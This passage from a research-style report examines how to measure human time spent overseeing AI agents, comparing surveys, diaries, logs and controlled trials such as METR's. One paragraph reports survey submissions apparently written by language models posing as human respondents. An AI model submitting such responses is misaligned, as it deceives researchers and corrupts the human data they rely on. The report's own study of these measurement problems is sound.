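Agent logs also undercount reading time, perhaps by more than clinical logs do, because a clinician checks a draft of a conversation she has just had, while a developer may be reading unfamiliar code. Agent logs have "black holes" too, such as the time someone spends working out what to ask before the first prompt or testing the result after the last one. Observers could measure these gaps for a few sessions per person. The Sutter results suggest averaging the gaps separately for each person, since habits probably explain much of the difference.

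The accuracy of login times applies less well to AI oversight. A clinic visit has a beginning, an end and one patient, and the physician has to be there, whereas an agent's user may leave while the agent is still working. At the Stanford hospital, logging in at a second workstation ended the first session, which prevented the double counting that parallel agent sessions can cause.

The eight hours of scheduled patient time also has no obvious equivalent in AI oversight. Eight hours of the supervisor's working time is a safer base than agent running time, which grows whenever someone starts a second agent.

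## Asking supervisors how they spent their time

A survey is the cheapest way to measure oversight time, but people don't keep track of their time, so they have to reconstruct it from memory. The size of their error depends a good deal on how much they have to remember and calculate to answer the question.

### Four ways to ask

Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes checking an agent's work on Monday, 90 on Tuesday, 20 on Wednesday, none on Thursday and 25 on Friday, for a total of two and a half hours.

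If asked for a *weekly total*, she would have to recall every episode, estimate its length and add up the lengths to answer accurately. She is more likely to think of one day and multiply by five, which gives 7.5 hours if she thinks of Tuesday and 1.25 if Monday. Even if she remembers perfectly, rounding the true total of 2.5 hours to two or three puts her off by 20%.

A few large answers can make up most of a survey's total. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults online, including 20,275 workers. Nine percent of the workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for over half of all the reported hours saved. If many of them took the time saved on one good day and multiplied it to get a weekly figure, the total is much too high, even if everyone else answered carefully.

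A *diary for yesterday* asks her to go through a single day in order. This is much easier to remember, but one day is a poor guide to her week. A diary filled in on Wednesday would show 90 minutes, and one filled in on Friday would show none. With many respondents spread evenly over the working week, such differences average out. The diary may still miss short episodes. If it has half-hour slots with room for one activity each, it will miss every two-minute glance at an agent.

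With a *time entry per task*, the supervisor records the time she spent on each piece of work as she finishes it. She has little to remember, but she must separate checking from the rest of the task, and decide which task to assign the time to when she moves between several agents. People also forget to make entries, and if she fills in the whole week on Friday afternoon, she is guessing, just as she would be if asked for a weekly total.

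Time per task also means little without the number of tasks. According to CBS News, a US Census Bureau survey found that a quarter of employees who use AI at work say it saves them less than an hour per task, while 15% say three hours and another 15% say four. But someone who saves half an hour every working day saves about ten hours a month, more than someone who saves four hours on one task a month.

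With *prompts at random moments*, the supervisor reports what she is doing at that moment. This is work sampling without the observer, and she has nothing to remember or add up. But she may ignore a prompt when she is busy, perhaps because an agent needs her attention, and a prompt can remind her to check on the agent.

| Form | What the person must do | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | Recall five days and add them up | Multiplying from one memorable day, and rounding |
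| Diary for yesterday | Reconstruct one day in order | Losing short episodes; an unusual day |
| Entry per task | Split each task's time into parts | Missing entries, or entries made days later |
| Random prompts | Report the present moment | Missing answers when the person is busy |

For most purposes the diary is the best compromise. It needs no equipment, and researchers can reduce its main weakness by surveying more people or asking the same people about several days. Random prompts are better for background monitoring, which people hardly notice themselves doing.

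### Wording the question

The most common fault in survey questions is letting respondents decide what counts as oversight. If a survey asks how many hours a week people "spend checking AI", one person will include time spent waiting for the agent and another will leave out the tests he ran. The questions below are invented, but most of the weak ones resemble questions in real surveys.

| Weak wording | Problem | Better wording |
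|---|---|---|
| How many hours a week do you spend checking AI? | "Checking" is vague, and the person has to average and add | On your last working day, how many minutes did you spend reading, testing or correcting something an AI system produced? Include checks in other programs. Leave out writing prompts and waiting. |
| Do you spend more or less time reviewing work now that you use AI? | The answer has a direction but no size | Ask for minutes of review on the last working day, and repeat the survey later |
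| Do you carefully review AI output? | Almost anyone would like to say yes | Think of the last AI output you used at work. What did you do before using it? (The options include "nothing".) |
| How much time did AI save you? | It mixes a memory with a guess | Ask how long the task took, then separately how long it would have taken without AI |

The last row matters because people's reports of how long a task took deserve more trust than their estimates of how long it would have taken without AI, which they never experienced.

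Comparisons between survey answers and logs of social media use support precise wording. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated how often they visited. It also cites recommendations to use specific wording and multiple-choice answers. People who supervise AI agents might make the same two errors, since they also check in often and briefly, but the size of the errors may differ.

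If the top option in a multiple-choice question is open-ended, such as "eight hours or more", the researcher has to guess an average for the people who choose it. In a distribution like the one Lazer and colleagues found, that guess would determine more than half of the total.

Software can catch impossible answers as people give them. WFH Research's *August 2026 SWAA Questionnaire* (2026), a survey about working from home, asks how many days people worked last week and then how many of those they worked at home. If the second number is larger, an error message explains why it can't be right. The survey also asks about each day of the week separately and defines a full day as six or more hours. A survey on oversight could similarly show a running total of minutes. It should store both the original and corrected answers, because some people will lower whichever number is nearest just to get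 to the next page.

Trying the questions out on a few people takes little effort and reveals many problems. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked three developers to think aloud while completing a draft survey about coding agents. The draft described five levels of autonomy in terms of the user's role, such as "approver" or "observer". The developers found these descriptions slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

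### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about what they gained from AI. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. On three questions about the value of their work, the median reported increase ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold.

The speed question asked how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. One value question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another had them imagine their team replacing them with identical people who had no AI, and asked "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" The last value question asked about a fraction of the value.

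Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Even if AI made no difference to the other 90% of the week, the calculated speedup would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. But the researcher would never have spent 120 hours on the website, and it may add very little to the value of the week's work. METR had expected a larger gap between the two measures.

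Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is harder to judge. METR designed the "months" and "fraction" questions to give matching answers, so someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also report producing half the value without it. But the answers differed noticeably. METR also looked closely at seven people who answered ten times or more to at least two value questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

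All four questions ask for counterfactual estimates, so none of them measures oversight time. The survey's most useful lesson for measuring oversight comes from a simpler question about how people divide their working time among activities. METR flagged an answer if the shares added up to 150% or more even on their lowest reading, and flagged it again at 300%. These impossible totals were by far the most common reason for a flag in the survey.

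Some of these answers may be less careless than they look, since people who supervise an agent while writing something else may honestly report both. In the invented hour from the first section, counting the report and the monitoring in full gave 92 minutes of activity in 60 minutes, or 153%, which would have been flagged. A total of 300% is harder to explain this way, because it would require an average of three activities at once throughout the day.

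METR gave each response points for its flags and removed the 10 responses, out of 359, that had more than five points. A time allocation that added up to 300% received only two points, too few to exclude a response on its own, and totals between 100% and 150% received none. Only about a third of respondents had no flags. METR considers the answers broadly consistent, which is fair for its main questions, but anyone using the time allocations would need a stricter filter.

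The other weakness is that the respondents may not be representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though many more of its staff and their professional contacts did. METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. When so few people respond, a modest difference in willingness to answer can change the result a lot. Suppose one developer in ten supervises agents all day, and these developers are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about AI. They would then make up a quarter of the respondents (0.3 / 1.2).

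METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about gains in value, which they might judge more objectively. This advice probably doesn't apply to oversight time, because a manager rarely sees how long someone spends reading an agent's work.

### What developers say about checking

Vella and Blincoe asked engineers their "more or less time" question twice, in October 2024 and April 2025. On their scale, the midpoint of 3 meant "about the same". Reviewing code was the only one of the six tasks with an average above 3, and only barely, at 3.03 in the first survey and 3.15 in the second.

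Among the 88 people whose answers the researchers could compare, the average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.16, which was not a statistically significant change. But many people changed their ratings, with 40% giving a higher one the second time and 23% a lower one.

This is weak evidence that AI makes people spend more minutes reviewing, but better evidence that reviewing takes up a larger share of the job, because the same engineers reported spending much less time writing code. If someone used to write for two hours and review for one, and now does an hour of each, the share of that time spent reviewing has risen from a third to half, even though they still review for an hour. Between the surveys, the balance shifted significantly from the three creative tasks toward the three checking tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging).

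Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Time spent on this work is close to oversight time as defined here. But they developed the idea partly from written comments, and none of the six tasks covers this work, so an engineer who spent an hour rewriting prompts had no obvious place to report it.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how closely they reviewed agents' code and actions. Of the respondents, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Among these careful reviewers, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant.

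Time spent reviewing code is a poor guide to time spent on approvals. A survey that asks only about "review" will probably miss approvals, and researchers will learn little about code review from a log of approvals.

The answers also show why "carefully" is a bad word to use in a survey question. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. The totals imply that at least 42 of them also said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code. They may have meant that they checked the design and the riskiest parts, or described what they think they ought to do. The survey had no questions about minutes spent or recent examples, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

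Wu and colleagues got only 203 usable responses from 583 submissions. They removed 251 because respondents finished in under 13 minutes, when the typical person in the pilot took 24. Five submissions contained text identifying them as coming from bots or language models. Another had identical ratings throughout five grids of questions and a written answer that began with "A strong survey response would be:". Researchers who pay strangers to report how long they spend checking AI now have to consider that AI may have written some of the responses.

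### Surveys by companies that sell AI

The most quoted figure for hours spent on oversight comes from Glean, which sells workplace AI software. According to its report *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers save 11 hours a week through AI but spend 6.4 hours "botsitting", including 2.3 hours giving the AI context and 2.2 supervising its output. HR Dive reports that Glean surveyed 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia.

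Glean also reports that botsitting takes up 37% of the time people spend on AI. If botsitting takes 6.4 hours a week, people spend about 17 hours a week with AI in total, or over two-fifths of a 40-hour week. That is possible for heavy users but high for an average.

It isn't clear whether people had already subtracted the 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours. They gained 11 hours if they had, and 4.6 if they hadn't. Newport's *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* summarises an interview in which Rebecca Hinds, head of Glean's Work AI Institute, suggested that workers are leaving out some of the time they spend waiting for agents. Newport calls that waiting "botsitting", but Glean's own description lists giving context, checking, debugging and rerunning prompts, not waiting. The 6.4 hours may therefore include only the time people spent interacting with AI, with waiting time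 being additional.

Glean sells products meant to improve workplace AI, so it has a commercial reason to find that workplace AI needs a lot of help. The figure may still be right, and it is sensible to measure giving context separately from checking output. The figure is worth following up, but it can't support a staffing plan until someone repeats the question and publishes the sample and wording.

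### Comparing surveys with chat logs

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of American workers with chat logs from three AI companies. Workers saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation and said which they did and which they used AI for. The companies' researchers had used software to sort chats into tasks. Bick and colleagues calculated how each source divided AI use among the same 332 work activities, and measured how closely the two sets of shares were correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares rose and fell exactly together. They then repeated the comparison with broader categories.

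| Sources compared | 332 activities | 37 activities | 9 activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The logs hardly agree with one another either, so their disagreement with people's answers isn't good evidence that people don't know what they use AI for. Bick and colleagues think much of the problem is how the software sorts chats. If an economics professor asks for help with data for a research project, the right category is researching a topic in her field. But the software has only a request about data to work from, so it may put the chat in a general data analysis category that doesn't belong to her occupation.

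Many chats therefore fall into a few general categories. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of use is editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. That category accounts for half of the squared disagreement between OpenAI's data and the survey.

These correlations are about which tasks people use AI for, not how long they spend on them. In the survey, someone who regularly uses AI on a task for two minutes counts the same as someone who uses it for two hours. OpenAI's data count messages, so a task that takes twenty short messages counts for more than one that takes a single long message. The correlations would still be low even if people reported their time perfectly.

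A survey about oversight and an agent's log can differ because they categorize the same work differently. A developer who reads a change, runs the tests and asks for a fix may call all of it "reviewing", while the log shows one command and one prompt. Before researchers treat a difference as misreporting, they need to agree on categories that both methods can apply and use both methods on the same people.

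### Reported savings and recorded hours in Denmark

Denmark has unusually good data for comparing what workers report with official records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations to take a survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 (22%) completed it. They could link every respondent to government records of earnings and hours, which they used to check that the respondents resembled the wider workforce.

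*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) describes a survey in which users of AI chatbots reported saving an average of 25 minutes on each day they used one. The survey also asked how often they used chatbots, so the researchers could calculate the time saved as a share of all working time. For example, someone who saves 25 minutes on two days of a 37-hour week saves 50 minutes, or 2.3%. The average across users was 2.8%. Because the survey asked two questions, people didn't have to work out a weekly total themselves. A similar pair of questions would suit oversight time.

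The same Danish users spent about 2.2% of their working hours actively using chatbots, or 49 minutes of a 37-hour week. Glean's figures imply around 20 times as much. The Danish workers answered a year earlier, included many teachers and office clerks, and mostly used chatbots rather than agents. Some of the gap must therefore be real, but usage would have to differ remarkably to explain all of it.

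Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared the recorded hours of users and non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no effect on average and could rule out changes larger than 2%. Even people who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable change in earnings.

The reported savings could still be real. 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and someone who finishes a report early and starts another works the same number of hours. Users did not turn the whole 2.8% into shorter hours, because the researchers would have seen a drop that large in the records. Humlum and Vestergaard also consider whether workers overestimate their savings, which takes an experiment to test.

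Some of the saved time may have gone into oversight. Workers described new tasks that AI had created for them, and 35% of the AI-related ones involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. This is a share of tasks rather than time, since nobody asked how long each one took.

### What only the person can report

About 10% of the Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had given them new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. It's debatable whether that counts as overseeing an AI system, but AI companies' logs couldn't record it because these teachers have no account. Logs also couldn't record a manager reading a printed AI summary, or a developer asking a colleague to look over an agent's code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% said they relied on another developer to review such code.

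Surveys also let researchers ask people for their reasons, which analysts of logs have to guess. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. They also found that 38% sometimes chose not to use an agent because guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the work themselves. Logs don't record that decision, although the person may have spent several minutes making it.

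People can also report how tiring the work is. Although 83% of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. An employer who looked only at time might conclude that a developer who spends two hours a day checking could easily take on more.

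## How far people misjudge the time AI saves them

To say how much time AI saved on a task, a person has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. Experiments can test such estimates by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the average times. In the two largest sets of experiments described here, people expected AI to save far more time than it did. They reported the time they spent working much more accurately, so reports of oversight time aren't necessarily as inaccurate as estimates of savings.

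### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known test is the METR trial by Becker and colleagues that also produced the labelled screen recordings. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They forecast how long each of their 246 tasks would take with AI and without it. METR then allowed AI on 136 tasks and banned it on the other 110, almost always deciding by a simulated coin flip.

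The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

METR calculated the 19% with a regression that allows for some tasks being harder than others:

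log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time is e^β − 1. Without adjusting for F, the gap would have been 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

The developers reported the task times used in this calculation. After each task, they wrote down how many minutes they had actively worked on it before and after another developer's review. METR checked these entries against the length of the screen recordings where it could. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% according to the developers' entries and 25% according to the recordings.

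In the trial, developers' time entries for each task contradicted their overall estimates of the time AI had saved them. Both were self-reports, so the trial didn't show that self-reports of time are worthless. The exit survey asked for the overall estimate as a single number, such as 2 if AI had made the developer twice as fast or 0.5 for twice as slow. METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task.

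The check against recordings supports the comparison between tasks done with AI and tasks done without it more strongly than it supports any single time entry. If everyone left out a tenth of their time on both kinds of task, the measured slowdown would be the same.

### Where the error lay

The developers could roughly rank their tasks, but they were too optimistic about nearly all of them. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without. They also had some idea of where AI would help. On the tasks where they predicted the largest savings, a third or more of the time, AI didn't slow them down.

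METR's published averages allow a rough guess at which forecasts were wrong. Tasks averaged two hours overall, and those done with AI took 34% longer than those without, before any adjustment. The times in the last column come from these two figures.

| Tasks | Average forecast | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 106 minutes | About 101 minutes |
| With AI allowed | 87 minutes | About 135 minutes |

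The developers' time forecasts were close for unaided work but about a third too low for work with AI, perhaps because they knew their projects very well but only 44% had used Cursor before.

The developers' estimate after the study must have been wrong for a different reason, because by then they had recorded how long each task took. Suppose one of them spent 20 hours on his AI tasks and said that AI had cut the time by 20%. His answer implies that the same tasks would have taken 25 hours without AI, but the trial's result suggests about 17. Either he overestimated the unaided time, or he answered from a general impression without checking his records.

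A developer who started out expecting AI to help could finish the study without noticing anything to change his mind. Each developer did only about eight tasks with AI allowed and eight without, and the tasks varied greatly in length. Judging by the spread of the forecasts, chance alone could easily shift the gap between a developer's two average times by half an hour, which is more than the roughly 20 minutes that a 19% slowdown adds to a typical task.

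### The follow-up

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results the following February. It collected data from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

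METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was banned.

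Leaving out the tasks that developers hold back can change the measured time saving a lot. Suppose AI cuts the time by 4% on the tasks they submit and by 50% on the ones they hold back. If they hold back 40% of their tasks, and all tasks would take equally long without AI, the real saving is about 22% (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 50). This assumes developers know which tasks AI helps with most, as they did in the first trial.

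Oversight time is also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while the agent ran, which made it difficult for them to report how long a task took. As with the hypothetical hour in the first section, the same task could show a saving or a loss depending on which time they counted.

The follow-up measured how long tasks took, so it can't show whether developers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them. An estimate of 20% was badly wrong in early 2025, but a returning developer who still believed it would have been close to the 18% that METR later measured, even if their judgment hadn't improved.

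### A minute's work with a chatbot

Much shorter tasks produce a similar pattern. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 American adults in total. The tasks all took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist and summarising a short passage. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, either alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

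| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The overall saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance. On the easy versions of the tasks, people took 60.2 seconds on average alone and 70.2 with AI, so the harder versions must have been roughly 25 seconds faster with AI. The effect also varied by task. With AI, people were 89 seconds faster at writing a five-sentence product review but 41 seconds slower at naming the colour that comes from mixing several others.

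As in METR's trial, people predicted their unaided time well but badly underestimated their time with AI. The predictions and timings came from separate samples, and although 307 people happened to be in both, the researchers compared only the averages. The study shows that people overestimate how much time AI will save before they start a task, but it doesn't show that people who have just used a chatbot misremember how long the task took.

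The researchers split the time with AI into three parts: writing the prompt, waiting for the model's response, and reading and using the response. They report 48.7 seconds for writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds for reading and using the response. These add up to 86.3 seconds, which equals the average total time with AI and leaves no time for waiting.

A companion study with 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), helps explain this. In that study, the model took an average of only 2.89 seconds to respond. If the model was about as fast in the later study, either those seconds are included in one of the other two parts or the averages cover slightly different sets of tasks.

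"Prompting" also covers more than writing prompts. The companion study measured it from the chatbot's first message to the user's last prompt, which makes sense for someone who asked a single question only if the chatbot opened with a greeting. The 48.7 seconds would then include reading the task and deciding what to ask, and in longer conversations also reading earlier answers. All of that is still interaction time, so people spent almost none of the 86 seconds waiting, and a faster model would have saved them about three seconds.

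### Why people overestimate the saving

Forgetting the time spent waiting and checking would explain little of the error in either experiment. In METR's labelled recordings, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting and about 9% reviewing AI output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who forgot all the waiting and reviewing would still remember about 104 minutes. To remember only 80, they would have to forget a third of the work. In the chatbot study, the predictions were 43 seconds too low, but the wait lasted only about three seconds.

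When asked, people also mention checking. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, collected 67 substantive answers about how they had lost time. Wrong or poor output appeared in 49% of the answers, prompting and steering in 21%, and verifying the output in 18%. One engineer in the survey by Vella and Blincoe complained of spending more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. The waiting that people forget could matter more now that agents run for longer, but these experiments can't show that.

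A second explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time, since AI often makes work feel easier without making it much shorter. In the chatbot study, people rated their effort at 2.36 out of 7 when working alone and 1.74 with AI, though the times barely differed. Harvey and colleagues found that clinicians' ratings of how hard they had to work fell by 44% with an AI scribe, while the logged time that frequent users spent on notes fell by 21%. They suggest that this relief may be part of the benefit when AI saves less time than people think.

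The evidence that people confuse time with effort is weaker. In the chatbot study, participants predicted the effort of using AI almost perfectly and overestimated the effort of working alone. If they had judged time by effort, they should have overestimated the time it takes to work alone too, but they predicted it well. Agents also don't make work feel easier for everyone. In the case study of engineers, 51% of technical users said agents lowered their mental load and 31% said agents raised it.

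The time savings people report are only partly related to how much they like the tool. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was 0.34, so satisfaction accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reported savings.

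The third explanation is that people have *no memory of the alternative*, which is doing the same task without AI. The forecasts in both experiments count against this, because people predicted well how long unaided work would take, but that work was familiar to them. One developer in METR's trial was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, and thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI, which nobody, including him, can check. The engineers in the case study said much of their agent use was in unfamiliar code or technologies, so this problem is probably more common in everyday use than in the trials. None of these studies tests the explanation directly.

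The developers in METR's first trial fixed their task lists before they knew which tasks would allow AI, so a changed choice of tasks can't explain the error. But the tasks might still have grown during the work. Developers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour they had forecast, although this difference could be due to chance, and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

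The choice of tasks matters much more in ordinary surveys. The engineers in the case study used agents for tasks they would otherwise have put off. METR (2026) illustrated the same problem with the researcher's website in its survey of technical workers.

The best-supported explanation is simply that people expect AI to be fast and that using it does little to change this expectation. The experts who forecast METR's result had done none of the tasks, so they could not have forgotten time spent waiting, yet their forecasts were further off than the developers'. The developers' estimate of the time AI saved them fell only from 24% to 20% over the study.

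The third study by Yu and colleagues tested the effect of experience directly. People first did two tasks alone or with AI, then chose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was. Some of this may be habit, since one participant explained only, "I used AI because it was there." Two tasks also give people much less experience than months of using an agent at work.

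### When people judge correctly, or too low

People can also underestimate how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's first trial with an earlier one in which freelance developers did a small, self-contained programming task. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The confidence interval for the 56% figure runs from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been right.

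Participants' estimates in the two trials differ by 15 percentage points (20% and 35%), while the measured effects differ by about 75 points. People may tend to give a moderately positive estimate regardless of the actual effect, which would be too high when AI slows them down and too low when it helps a great deal. With only two trials, the evidence for this is limited.

In a more recent experiment, people were at least right that working with an agent was faster. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, and users said they liked agents for being quick. Because every group used AI, the study can't show whether the students overestimated the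 total time it saved them.

It does show where some of the saved time may have come from. The agent's users did much worse on questions about their own code, and those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. A student who saved time by not checking could truthfully report that saving, like the careless analyst in the first section.

Clinicians have also been right that AI saves them time. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* found that clinicians' comments about saving time agreed with a fall in the logged time they spent on notes. Their own estimates were fairly modest, such as 15 minutes a day or two hours a week, and one found the tool "far less time-saving" than expected. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, most clinicians said that AI summaries of patients' records saved them time. Logged review time fell from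 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. That saves six minutes over a day of 20 visits, so the clinicians could be right that they saved time and still overestimate how much.

METR's technical staff may have judged too low, since their estimates of their own speedup were below those from their transcripts.

Comparing estimates from some studies with measurements from others may exaggerate how badly people misjudge the time AI saves them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that self-reported and vendor-published gains were the highest and independently measured effects the lowest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. But the studies also differ in their tasks and in what they measure, such as hours or the number of code changes. Studies that collect both an estimate and a measurement from the same people are much better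 evidence of misjudgment, but few exist.

### What this implies for reported oversight time

None of these studies compared the oversight time people reported with the time they actually spent. It would be wrong to apply the 39-percentage-point gap from METR's first trial to an answer such as "I spent 40 minutes checking", because that gap concerns a comparison with work that never happened rather than a recollection of time spent.

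The developers' time entries for each task gave nearly the same result as the recordings in the trial, which is modest evidence that such entries are reliable. But the entries covered whole tasks, and METR didn't ask how much of that time developers spent checking the AI's work. A developer could correctly report two hours for a task and still be wrong about how much of it was checking.

Estimated savings are a bad starting point for calculating oversight time, because the whole error in the estimate carries over to the result. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With AI, she writes code for 30 minutes and spends the rest of the time overseeing the AI. If she believes that AI cuts the total time by 20%, she will calculate a total of 48 minutes, including 18 of oversight. If the task actually takes 19% longer with AI, the total is about 71 minutes and oversight takes 41, so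 her estimate of oversight time is less than half the real figure.

Forecasts of oversight time may also be unreliable. In the chatbot study, people spent almost all their time with AI interacting with it, and they predicted only half of that interaction time. An employer who asks staff how long it will take to supervise a new agent will therefore probably get low answers, although nobody knows whether the error is as large for a two-hour task as for a one-minute one. A short pilot in which people record their time after each task would be safer than relying on forecasts.

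Even an accurate figure for hours saved can leave out the time other people spend on oversight. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* asked respondents only how much time their own tools had saved or added, which excluded the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. If one engineer saves an hour by sending out an agent's code without reading it, and a colleague spends 50 minutes checking it, the first engineer can truthfully report saving an hour. The colleague's 50 minutes appear only if the survey has a separate question about time spent on other people's AI output.

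## Estimating background monitoring and the supervision of several agents

Recording the time spent on each task worked fairly well in METR's first trial, but in the follow-up it was hard for some developers who did other work while an agent ran. METR considers its time data unreliable for people who used several agents at once.

Much of the difficulty in measuring oversight time comes from background monitoring. Suppose a developer looks up from a report eight times in an hour to check on an agent, for 15 seconds each time. These glances total 2 minutes, as in the hypothetical hour in the first section. A log would not show them, an observer would probably record them as report writing, and the developer is unlikely to remember them by evening.

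### What supervisors do while agents run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did look at the reasoning or the action logs only skimmed them. The researchers suspect this was because developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards. Some noticed trouble in other ways, such as when an agent ran for unusually long.

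These answers seem to conflict with those of Pu and colleagues' interviewees, most of whom said they often watched the agent. This may be partly because people differ in what they count as watching. A developer who glances at a spinning icon to see whether the agent has finished is monitoring it, but could truthfully say she never reads its reasoning.

The same person may also switch between monitoring and waiting, as Park and colleagues saw developers do. They looked for these stages in Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, and in 30 threads they marked 73 passages about monitoring, 74 about waiting and 366 about reviewing finished work. The counts reflect what people write about, not how they spend their time, and the researchers had picked threads with many passages about supervision. One developer in the discussions had set up automatic monitors to catch stuck agents, so software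 did some of the checking.

People who run several agents describe a busier routine. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly do this. Eight usually had three sessions open. On average, they estimated that they did 45% of their coding with parallel sessions and 49% with a single one. They had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting, but all 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents was extra work. One who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". They still missed things, and sometimes returned to a session to find the agent had been waiting for an answer.

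### Catching the glances

None of these interviews produced a figure in minutes. At least five methods can produce one, or something close to it, and they differ a good deal in what they count as attention.

*Window-focus records* show which window is in front and when that changes. Pu and colleagues measured how long people spent away from the agent's tab when they tested Sidecar, a tool designed to make staying with a working agent more worthwhile. Sidecar seemed to reduce that time. But participants described keeping track of the agent even after they had left, so time away from the tab includes some monitoring.

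How well window-focus records work also depends on how people arrange their screens. Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed kept every session visible at once, so they could check on an agent without changing windows. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch to it. Window-focus records would capture nearly every check by those four but hardly any by the first ten.

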